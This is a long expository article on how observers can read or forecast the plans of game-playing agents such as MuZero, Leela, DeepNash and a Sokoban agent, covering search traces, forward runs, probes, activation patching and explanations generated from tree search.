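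Suppose an observer wants to know why MuZero rejected an unusual move. The reason in the search trace depends on the model's predictions after that move, and those predictions are least reliable when the move is unusual. A low value may reflect a real weakness in the move or simply the model's lack of experience with it. Playing the move on a real board and searching again removes only the first step of model error, because the new search still uses the model to predict the results of later moves.

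### When the policy network would have chosen the same move

Hamrick and colleagues studied where search helps MuZero by removing it from different parts of the process. They scored each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained policy to 100% for full MuZero, using eight tasks: Ms. Pacman, a simplified version of it with changing mazes, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body.

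| Where the agent used search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of look-ahead, for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Full search for both, but none at play time | 90.3% |
| Full search throughout | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. In another test, which left out Go, removing search from fully trained agents lowered their performance by only 7.4 percentage points. Search during play mattered a lot in two of the eight tasks, Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright.

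The benefit of search depends on the game and the training. He et al. found that their agents did substantially better with search than with the policy network alone, throughout training and in all three of their games. Both studies measured scores, and a search could change many moves without changing the final score. To find out how often search matters, a researcher could record at each turn whether the move chosen after the search differs from the policy network's first choice.

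If the move the agent chooses after searching differs from the one it would have made without searching, the search trace contains the values that changed the decision, and it is good evidence of why the agent moved as it did. If the moves are the same, the predicted line is still a record of what the agent computed, but the choice didn't depend on it.

The search may still have checked the policy network's choice, since a poor value could have overturned it. The selection formula determines how strong this check is. Suppose the prior is 0.80 for move A and 0.15 for move B, and the agent settles on A. MuZero rescales its mean values so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. On that scale, B would have needed a mean about 0.22 higher than A's to match A's visit count within 50 simulations, the number MuZero used in Atari games. With 800 simulations, as in its board games, a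 lead of about 0.06 would have been enough. Agreement between the policy network and a short search is therefore weak evidence that the line's values support the move.

The policy network learned to predict the visit counts of earlier searches, so its preference for a move may come from those searches. A line found at play time might resemble the calculations that taught the network to prefer the move. But the trace does not record the earlier searches, and the networks used in them have since changed.

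### What a decoded image can show

A decoder seems to make latent states readable. If the observer can see a board at every node of the tree, MuZero's trace looks much like AlphaZero's.

One difficulty is that Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent. The total that training reduced was

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · L_decoder + λ_c · L_consistency

where the last term, which they used only in the Atari games, pulls each imagined state towards the state that h computes from the real screen. The decoder term pushes the whole model to keep whatever the decoder needs for its images. An ordinary MuZero agent has no such incentive and may discard information that the decoded agent keeps. The agents with decoders played about as well overall as those without, but similar play doesn't imply similar latent states.

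In their own tests, the quality of the images was only loosely connected to how well the agent played. In Breakout, with the consistency term switched on, the agent scored 384 when the weight λ_d was 1 and the images were mostly wrong, and 359 when the weight was 25 and the images were much better. Guei and colleagues saw no clear trend across their settings.

The missing ball is even more revealing, because Breakout consists of hitting a ball with a paddle. An agent that scores over 350 points almost certainly has some information about where the ball is going. But the ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds very little to the decoder's error. An object can therefore be absent from the decoded image and still affect the agent's choice. As with probes, the decoder may also draw a stone perfectly from information that the value network never uses.

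Training the decoder after the model is frozen avoids the first difficulty. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) did this with a model that had learned to track a triangle. When the agent could move the triangle but not rotate it, the decoded image was a round blur in the right place, because the latent state had kept the triangle's position but lost its orientation. When the agent could also rotate it, the image showed a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

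Blur can also come from a poor decoder. *LePlanner* (2026) describes two decoders, also trained afterwards, for viewing the plans of an agent that works in a 192-dimensional latent space. One reproduced new images almost perfectly, so errors in its images of a plan could be attributed to the model. The other was only 3.7 times better than always guessing the average image. Its images showed where the main objects were, but their blur was not reliable evidence of errors in the model. The blur that Guei and colleagues found in boards deep in the tree may also come from the decoder, if it was not trained on similar states.

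A clear image decoded from a model's state can also mislead. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) built a model whose states could be decoded perfectly, then added errors to its predictions of what happens next. Decoding stayed perfect while the agent's score fell. Every image decoded from such a model's search tree would be clear but would show the wrong future.

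To detect this, they propose running the model ahead on a series of actions, taking the same actions in the real environment, and comparing the predicted latent state with the one the model computes from the real outcome. Perfect agreement scores 100%. They tested three recent types of model on simple control tasks. One of them, TD-MPC2, scored 97% at ten steps on a cart-and-pole task when it received exact positions and speeds, but only 30% when it received images. Agents could still earn high rewards when their predictions were very inaccurate. These tasks have smooth motion and no opponent, so the figures don't apply to Go or chess. The same comparison would still work for any game in which an observer can play out the predicted moves.

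Other researchers have tried to make latent states easier to read from the start. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) divide each state in a MuZero-style search into vectors, roughly one for each object in the scene. They train the model to predict the vectors that a fixed image-processing network will produce at the next step, which ties the imagined states to real images. The agent also scores how relevant each object is to its policy and value, so an observer could see that a search gave weight to one block and ignored another. Vakhitov and colleagues caution that the scores are learned weights and do not identify causes. To test whether the value depends on an object, a researcher would have to alter that object's vector and see whether the value changes.

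## What can be known in advance about an agent that does not search

MuZero's search trace is hard to interpret, but it contains a line of play and some numbers for the moves MuZero rejected. A searchless policy leaves no such trace. Before the policy moves, an observer can obtain a probability or a score for each legal move in the current position and, from many networks, an estimate of the result. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) point out in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* that chess networks of this kind output only move probabilities and the chances of a win, draw and loss. If a move has a probability of 0.02, the observer knows that the network does not favour it, but not whether any reply makes it bad, or which reply does.

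### From probabilities to actions

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it acts. Five copies of one network control the five heroes. About 7.5 times a second, each copy takes in what its team can see, computes a probability for every available action, and samples one action from those probabilities. A game lasts about 20,000 of these steps. The network also outputs a value, and it carries a memory of 4,096 numbers from each step to the next.

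Training the agent to take account of rewards 6 to 12 minutes ahead made it stronger, so an action may well serve a distant aim. But its output covers only the next 0.13 seconds. Berner and colleagues ask whether an agent plans to attack a tower, one of the enemy's buildings, or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The action probabilities could be the same in both cases. An observer could still know in advance the order in which heroes would buy items, because a hand-written script decided it instead of the network.

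AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, also has a memory. According to Berner and colleagues, it builds each action in parts, each depending on the earlier ones, but the whole sequence specifies only one command. AlphaStar's value network learned from the full game state, including what the policy could not see, so an observer limited to the agent's view would lack some of the inputs needed to compute the network's estimate.

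DeepNash, another DeepMind agent, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people online. DeepNash samples a piece to move, then a destination. The randomness is deliberate, because an opponent who could predict its moves could exploit them.

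DeepNash adjusts its network's move probabilities before choosing a move. It drops every option below 3% and rounds the rest to sixteenths, so raw probabilities of 0.60, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.01 become 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. It does this because small chances of a blunder accumulate over a Stratego game, which can last 2,000 moves. A 0.1% chance at each of one player's 1,000 moves would give about a 63% chance of at least one blunder.

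DeepNash also looks ahead a little, although its makers describe it as playing without search. It checks each candidate move against the opponent's possible replies and removes the move if even an optimistic estimate falls clearly below the value of the current position. This check affected fewer than 1.5% of its turns in the online matches. On those turns, an observer with access to the program could see which move it rejected and why.

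### Searchless chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* how well a chess network could play by learning from a search program's evaluations. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion values, which they used to train transformers with up to 270 million parameters.

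The network takes a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. The agent repeats this for every legal move and plays the move with the highest average winning chance. An observer therefore gets a score for each move, but not the moves expected to follow. Stockfish searched ahead to produce the training values, but the dataset kept only those values and the best moves.

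The largest network is the searchless agent mentioned earlier, rated 2895 against people in online blitz but much lower against other programs. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it could switch between different ways of winning and never finish the game. In one position, a smaller version chose a mate in five over a mate in three because both moves fell into the highest range of scores. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves whenever all five scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed that they were winning. An observer who knew only the network would mispredict some of these moves.

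Searchless networks have improved since then. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, Leela's Chessformer network finished above DeepMind's largest network, by 75 points when playing from its policy and by 167 when playing from its value output. Bhaskar and colleagues describe BT5, a newer Leela network, as near-superhuman without search. Ratings vary with the test. *CHSM8* (2026) rates DeepMind's three networks between 2403 and 2584 against Stockfish, with the middle-sized one highest. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games. Search still adds a great deal. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network scored 2292 with its policy alone and 2858 with 400 simulations per move.

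### Running the policy forward

An observer can make a substitute for the principal variation by setting up the current position in a simulator and recording the moves as the policy plays both sides, choosing each move the way the agent would.

How well the line predicts the game depends on how the agent uses its probabilities to choose moves. Suppose the agent gives its top move a probability of 0.8 at each of three turns, and the opponent replies as in the line. If the agent always plays its top move, the game will follow the line. If it samples, the chance that it plays all three top moves is 0.8³, or about 51%.

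Miłosz and colleagues tested both ways of playing on forced-mate puzzles, using Leela's BT4 network. The last column is a geometric mean over the puzzles.

| Forced mate in | Solved by always playing the top move | Chance of sampling the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 16.1% |

The spread of possible lines also varies between networks. There are 197,281 legal ways to play the first four plies of a chess game. When BT4 samples its moves, it takes about 22,000 lines to cover 95% of its play. After Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further without any term to keep its play varied, a single line accounted for 99.9%. One forward run would have predicted the retrained network's play against itself almost perfectly, but would have been nearly useless for predicting the original's.

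Following the most likely move at each turn does not always give the most likely line. Suppose an agent plays A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45, and its most likely next move has probability 0.5 after A and 0.95 after B. The line through A then occurs about 28% of the time and the line through B about 43%. For an agent that samples its moves, simulating many continuations and counting how often an event occurs is usually better. If the players exchange queens within ten plies in 870 of 1,000 runs, the observer can forecast the exchange at 87%, give or take two percentage points, provided the simulation matches the game.

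Forward runs have an advantage over a principal variation at later moves, because a searchless policy does the same amount of computation at every ply. The probabilities at ply 13 of a forward run are the ones the agent will use if that position arises. The late moves of a principal variation are based on very few visits, and the agent will search again before it plays them. The simulator for a forward run must reproduce all of the network's inputs, which for OpenAI Five include its memory. An observer could also run a search agent forward, with a full search at every turn, but at 800 simulations per move this takes hundreds of times as much computation.

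### A forecast or a cause

When an observer produces a line by running the policy forward, that line plays no part in choosing the current move, and the agent would have made the same move without it. An agent that searches, by contrast, uses the values in its search lines to select the move, so a different value at the end of a line can change the choice.

An observer who only wants a forecast can ignore this difference and use whichever line more often matches the moves played. A forward run can be the better guide because it reproduces the agent's lack of a plan. Someone who saw DeepMind's chess network start a mate in five might expect it to complete that mate, but a run of the network alone would show whether it was about to switch to another way of winning.

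A forward run can show what follows from a move, but not why the agent chose it. In one match, DeepNash could have captured a 6 with its 9, its second-highest piece, but the capture was not among the three moves it might play. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the 9 secret was probably worth more than the capture. A forward run might show the 9 staying hidden for twenty turns and then winning a better piece. That would show a benefit of declining the capture, but not that the benefit influenced the network.

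Changing the input would be a better test. DeepNash's input includes what the opponent can deduce about DeepNash's own pieces. A researcher could mark the 9 as revealed, change nothing else, and see whether the capture became likely. If it did, DeepNash probably passed up the capture partly to keep the 9 hidden.

Forward runs do have an indirect link to the cause of a move. Agents such as DeepNash and OpenAI Five learned by playing against themselves, so a run may resemble the games that trained the network to prefer the move. The run can therefore suggest why training produced that preference, but it does not show what the network computed when it chose the move, which may have included some look-ahead in its activations.

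Suppose a predicted line of play shows the agent losing its queen on its third turn. In a search program, an operator could correct the value of that position, and the search would carry the correction back to the current move. A searchless agent doesn't use such a line to choose its move, so correcting one produced by running the agent forward has no effect. The operator has to retrain the network or add a check during play, as was done for DeepNash.

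Retraining can damage play elsewhere. When Miłosz and colleagues trained BT4 directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Training it through self-play was safer but could not repair every mistake. Their two most successful versions corrected the mistake in about 41% of the positions where the original network had given the right move a probability above 0.3, and in none of the 390 where it had given less than 0.05. The original network's move probabilities therefore give some idea of which mistakes self-play training can fix. Forward runs help find the mistakes and check the repair.

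A designer can also have an agent use forward runs to choose its moves. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) did this for Stratego in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their agent, Ataraxos, repeatedly guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves with its own network, and evaluates the resulting positions. It then adjusts its move probabilities for the current turn and picks a move. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Because the lines Ataraxos plays out affect its choice, they are evidence of why it moved, whereas similar lines from DeepNash's network would only be forecasts.

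### Where forward runs fail

Hidden information makes it hard even to set up the position from which to forecast play. Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of pieces, and an observer who sees only one side must guess the other. Ataraxos uses a separate network to make this guess. An observer who sees both sides can start from the true position and may forecast the game better than the agent could. But that forecast can mislead about the agent's aims. For example, it might show DeepNash losing a piece to a hidden bomb, even though DeepNash had no way of knowing the bomb was there.

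No simulator can remove the uncertainty that comes from chance. If an agent samples among three moves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an observer who doesn't know the random numbers it will draw can't predict its move correctly more than half the time. Dice or shuffled cards add branches that the observer can only sample.

In real-time games, predictions of exact action sequences soon become unreliable. Ten seconds of Dota 2 contain 75 actions for each hero and 375 for the team. An observer who could predict each action with 99% accuracy would get the whole sequence right about 47% of the time for one hero and 2% for the team. Broader forecasts, such as whether the team will attack a tower, are more realistic.

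The simulation must also run faster than the game. OpenAI ran its training games at about half speed so that it could run more of them at once. At that speed, a forecast of the next ten seconds would take twenty seconds to produce. Some games have faster simulators, such as Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a searchless agent that beat the game's two strongest human players, and a simulator that runs at over 40 million frames a second on one graphics processor. Where no simulator exists, the observer has to learn a model of the game, and forward runs then contain the same kinds of error as MuZero's imagined positions.

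A forward run, like a search, assumes that the opponent chooses moves as the agent would. For games against people, the observer can instead use a network trained to predict human moves. Maia-3, the most accurate such network that Monroe and colleagues report, correctly predicts 57.1% of moves in online blitz chess. The three-turn line in the earlier example includes two replies by the opponent. If the observer predicted each reply at that average rate, the chance of predicting the whole line correctly would fall from 51% to about 17%.

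## Signs of look-ahead inside policy networks

A forward run shows the moves a searchless policy would make later, but the network computes each move separately, when it reaches that position. The network might also work out some of those later moves while choosing the current one. If so, the agent would have something closer to a plan than a set of probabilities, and an observer with access to its activations might be able to read that plan in advance.

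Researchers look for such plans in three main ways. They train probes to predict later moves from the network's activations. In activation patching, they run the network on a position, replace the activations at one place in the network with those from a slightly altered position, and measure how the output changes. In ablation, they set some activations or connections to zero and again measure how the output changes. Unlike probes, patching and ablation test whether the output depends on the information about later moves.

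### Two plies ahead in Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied one of Leela's policy networks without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector of activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents future moves in the vectors of the squares those moves involve.

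They needed positions where looking ahead would matter, so they started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the smaller network to predict the opponent's reply, so that the line was forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

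In one of these puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though no piece goes to h4 until the third ply.

To test this with patching, the researchers made an altered version of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. They selected changes that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but barely affected the smaller network. Such a change probably matters for a reason that simple rules of thumb miss.

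They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the target square of the third ply in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the altered square and the target square of the first ply. This effect averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

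They also found a connection that carries this information to the first move. A transformer passes information between squares through attention heads, each with 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head in layer 12, the weight linking the third ply's target square to the first ply's was often large. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

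The result depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the filtered puzzles without this pattern, most effects were weaker, and removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the single weight.

Other heads follow the moves of one kind of piece, such as rooks or knights. When the third ply was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land, and they did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles with lines longer than three plies, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to use some consequences of the later move, such as what the rook would attack from its new square.

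The probe starts from the target square of the first move, which it takes from the policy's output. It compares that square's vector with the vectors of all 64 squares and picks the most likely target for the third ply. A second step finds the square the piece will leave. The probe predicted the third-ply target square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained the same way on a network with random weights reached only 15%, so most of the accuracy must come from the trained network rather than the probe.

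These results are good evidence that the network uses information about its own next move when it chooses the current one, at least in hard tactical puzzles with one forced line. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines, as a search does.

### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to the same network to see how far ahead it looks. Counting both players' moves, he found traces of moves up to the seventh, which is the player's own fourth. The signal weakens with distance, and the probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network.

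The effects also varied with the pattern of target squares. Patching one of the player's later moves had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the later move went elsewhere. It had little effect when the later move landed on the same square as the opponent's reply. The layer-12 head responded similarly to these patterns whether they occurred at the start of a line or further along it. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several depths instead of learning a separate rule for each.

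The evidence for the opponent's moves was weaker. Probes could find them to some extent, but patching their target squares had little direct effect, except where the player's own moves used the same squares. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may have been too obvious to matter. An observer can therefore recover some of the moves in a line without finding evidence that each one affected the choice.

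To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 positions in which two first moves were roughly equal and Leela gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third ply in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compared the two lines. This result is the closest these studies come to finding the rejected branches of a search tree, although Cruz had to choose both lines before looking for them.

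Cruz acknowledges that his results cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 is strong whenever a rook can reach h4. Activations on h4 would then affect the choice, and a probe could detect the rook move, even if the network had never worked out the position after the sacrifice. Either mechanism would help an observer predict the next moves in familiar positions, but the learned pattern could fail in positions where some detail prevents checkmate.

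### A plan laid out on a board

The evidence is stronger for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent must push every box onto a target in a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays this game. Its network has a memory arranged as a grid that matches the 8×8 board, and updates it three times before each move.

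Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct answer came from what the agent went on to do. Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board.

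When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Some routes had gaps, but an observer could often see how the agent was going to solve the whole puzzle.

To test whether the agent depended on these routes, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the agent and 25 with a short and a long route for a box, then used rotations and reflections to make 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probes' learned vector for "never" to the agent's memory along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted the change as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added vectors from untrained probes.

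| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the untrained probes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so a single successful change would prove little. The averages for the trained probes are much higher, most clearly in the third layer. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also switched to the long route, which suggests that the agent had formed a new plan.

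The plan takes time to form. When the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of a level, its network updated its memory 15 more times, and the decoded routes predicted its later behaviour better. In individual levels, several routes seemed to grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one case, the agent first planned an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a detour. Reading the plan too early can therefore mislead an observer, as can reading the main line of a search that is still running.

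### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design and found a plan in it that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also saw the agent sometimes walk in circles at the start of a level. These moves achieve nothing on the board, but they give the network more time to compute, and training rewarded the habit. Their purpose would be hard to guess from the moves alone.

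Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and the researchers inspected every one by hand. They found that 59 of them store paths. In a channel for moves to the right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network builds a path in four stages:

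1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends each path a little at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
3. It assigns negative numbers to obstacles. These spread back along any path that runs into one and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

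To check the last stage, the researchers built a level with two equally good paths. One path normally became dominant within a couple of steps, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections between the two competing channels.

Clearing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since clearing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

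The channels also gave better control over the agent than probes did. In one test, the researchers tried to change the agent's next action. They succeeded 86.3% of the time by changing the channels for box movements and 82.5% of the time with a probe for those movements. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that probes also rely on channels that merely correlate with the plan, so a probe can predict an agent's moves well but identify the wrong place to change them.

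Their account also explains why the agent usually takes the shorter of two routes. The training reward includes a small penalty for each step, but the path channels do not represent length. Paths grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the other. By exploiting this mechanism, the researchers could make the agent choose the longer path. An observer who saw only the finished plan could easily be wrong about why the agent chose that route.

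This much detail is possible partly because the network stores its plan in the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network, but it is still unclear how common such plans are.

### Solutions the network finds but does not play

A network may represent a good line without playing it. Sandmann and colleagues studied this in Leela by finding the move the policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the network's normal output stage. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the right move ranked first after some middle layer but no longer did in the final output.

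Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves of the solution had been played, so the network could finish the winning line even though it did not choose the first move. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead.

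Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether the network had looked ahead in these positions or a middle layer had hit on the right move by luck. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third ply's target square lowered the log odds of the right move more than did 95% of patches to random squares. Of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the test, 85.9% met this criterion. A probe found the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

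The network's preference for the right move also partly depended on this look-ahead. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move still led just before the final layer. When the single weight identified by Jenner and colleagues was removed, the right move lost its lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed instead. The researchers regard 29.9% as a minimum, because the same information can reach the first move by other routes. Still, some middle layers may have reached the right move without looking ahead.

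The program's own value network offers further evidence that the policy was wrong. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's move. However, its estimates did not reflect the win before the right move was played. The player's estimated chance of winning averaged 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the right move.

A search uses that difference because it evaluates the positions after each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training games on every forgotten puzzle. It stopped after a median of 861 visits and gave the right move an average of 93.1% of them. The policy network learns to predict each move's share of visits, so training on these positions would have favoured the right move. The researchers conclude that the network had learned a preference for safe moves that usually works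 and applied it to positions where it fails.

Much shorter searches also corrected many of the errors. With its normal playing settings, Leela chose the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight visits, and in 97.8% when limited to 800.

To test for a preference for safety, the researchers changed the network's activations just before the final layer. They used Stockfish 8's hand-written threat score to find a change that would reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's output. They chose the strength of the change on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, 53 of which were also among the forgotten puzzles and were excluded from the test. The altered network solved 71.7% of the remaining 8,595 forgotten puzzles.

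This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, but the change may do more than uncover solutions the network had already found, because it also solved 34.4% of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network play more aggressively would help even where it had not found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues did check whether their change simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this accounted for only part of its effect. With the change, the network solved 519 ordinary puzzles it had previously failed, but it also failed 129 it had previously solved.

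The final layer discards some winning sacrifices but makes the network much stronger overall. In the researchers' tournament, a policy read off just before the final layer had an Elo rating of 1670, while the complete network reached 2268.

A forgotten puzzle can mislead an observer about what the network will play. The activations contain a later move of the winning line, and there is good evidence that this move affects the network's calculations, but the network plays something else, so the line never happens. A plan found inside a network is therefore a candidate for what the agent will do, and the observer still has to check it against the network's final output.

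### Recovered plans and search traces

A search trace includes a full line of play and evidence about rejected moves, which is much more than researchers have recovered from Leela's policy network. The probe of Jenner and colleagues finds only one later move, and it must be given the first move. In forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues supplied the first move of the solution. An observer who didn't know the solution would have started from the move the policy preferred, which was wrong.

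The Sokoban plans are more complete because they can cover the rest of the puzzle. But the arrows give only the next push from each square, so they do not fully determine the order of the moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network tracks some of that order in separate long-term channels. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over. The arrows also do not estimate how much worse another route would be.

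Search traces are available for any position, whereas the chess results come from a small and unusual selection. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because they couldn't know which line to look for in the others. Their probe's 92% accuracy therefore can't be assumed to hold in a normal game. In a quiet position with five reasonable moves, there may be no single future move to find. Bush and colleagues tested their probes on ordinary Sokoban levels, so their results are better evidence about typical play, although they designed their own levels for the experiments in which they changed the agent's plan.

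Researchers using a probe also have to rule out that the probe is computing the answer itself. Search traces don't have this problem, because the program stores the numbers as it searches. A useful baseline is a probe on a network with random weights. In the chess study, this baseline scored 15%, well above the 1.6% expected from guessing among 64 squares, probably because random weights still pass on information about the position. The probe on the trained network scored much higher, which rules out that the probe alone computes the answer, but the network may still represent something closely related to the future move, such as a weak square near the enemy king, rather than the move itself.

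The causal role of a search trace is much easier to establish because the rule that turns its numbers into a move is known. For Leela's policy network, patching shows that a square matters, but nobody has a formula linking the represented line to the final probabilities. In Sokoban, researchers can at least change the plan and watch the agent follow the new one, but editing a forward run changes nothing.

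Recovering a plan also takes far more work than reading a printed main line. To train their chess probe, Jenner and colleagues needed access to the network's activations and about 15,700 puzzles with known solutions. Taufeeque and colleagues examined 96 channels by hand and could not interpret 21 of them. A new network would require new probes. A trained probe, though, needs only one pass through the network, whereas a search of 800 visits needs hundreds of passes.

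Running a search with Leela's network would avoid this work, but the result may mislead an observer if the agent plays without search. In most forgotten puzzles, the search would predict the winning sacrifice, but the agent would play its quiet move.

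## Predicted lines explained in words

Visit counts and decoded activations mean little to most players, so researchers have also built systems that put predicted lines into words. Some of these systems describe a search that has already chosen the move, and a reader can check their sentences against the stored tree. Others use a language model that gives a move, a line and reasons without searching, so there is no tree to check them against. Either kind of explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, that is, without describing what actually led to the move.

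### Explanations written from a recorded search

Ludii is a software platform with more than 1,400 games, many of them obscure. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) built an MCTS agent for Ludii that explains its moves without any expert knowledge of the game. Hand-written rules select the most informative facts from the search, and templates turn them into sentences.

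Besides visit counts and mean values, the agent can use data that some extensions of MCTS record. One extension keeps an upper and a lower bound on the result of each position, and the two meet when the search has proved a win or a loss. In a position from Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board, the chosen move had a mean value of 0.46, equivalent to a 73% chance of winning. The bounds, unlike the mean, showed that the move wins by force, so the explanation included the proven win in two turns and the moves most likely to follow.

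An explanation can report correct numbers but give the wrong reason for a move. In a Gomoku position, the agent chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the highest being 100%. The explanation attributed the choice to a second statistic, which measures how well a move does when a player makes it at any later point in a simulation. But the search had not proved that the 100% move wins, so that estimate probably came from very few simulations, and the move's low visit count may better explain the agent's choice. Kowalski and colleagues present worked examples of this kind but no user study or scored test.

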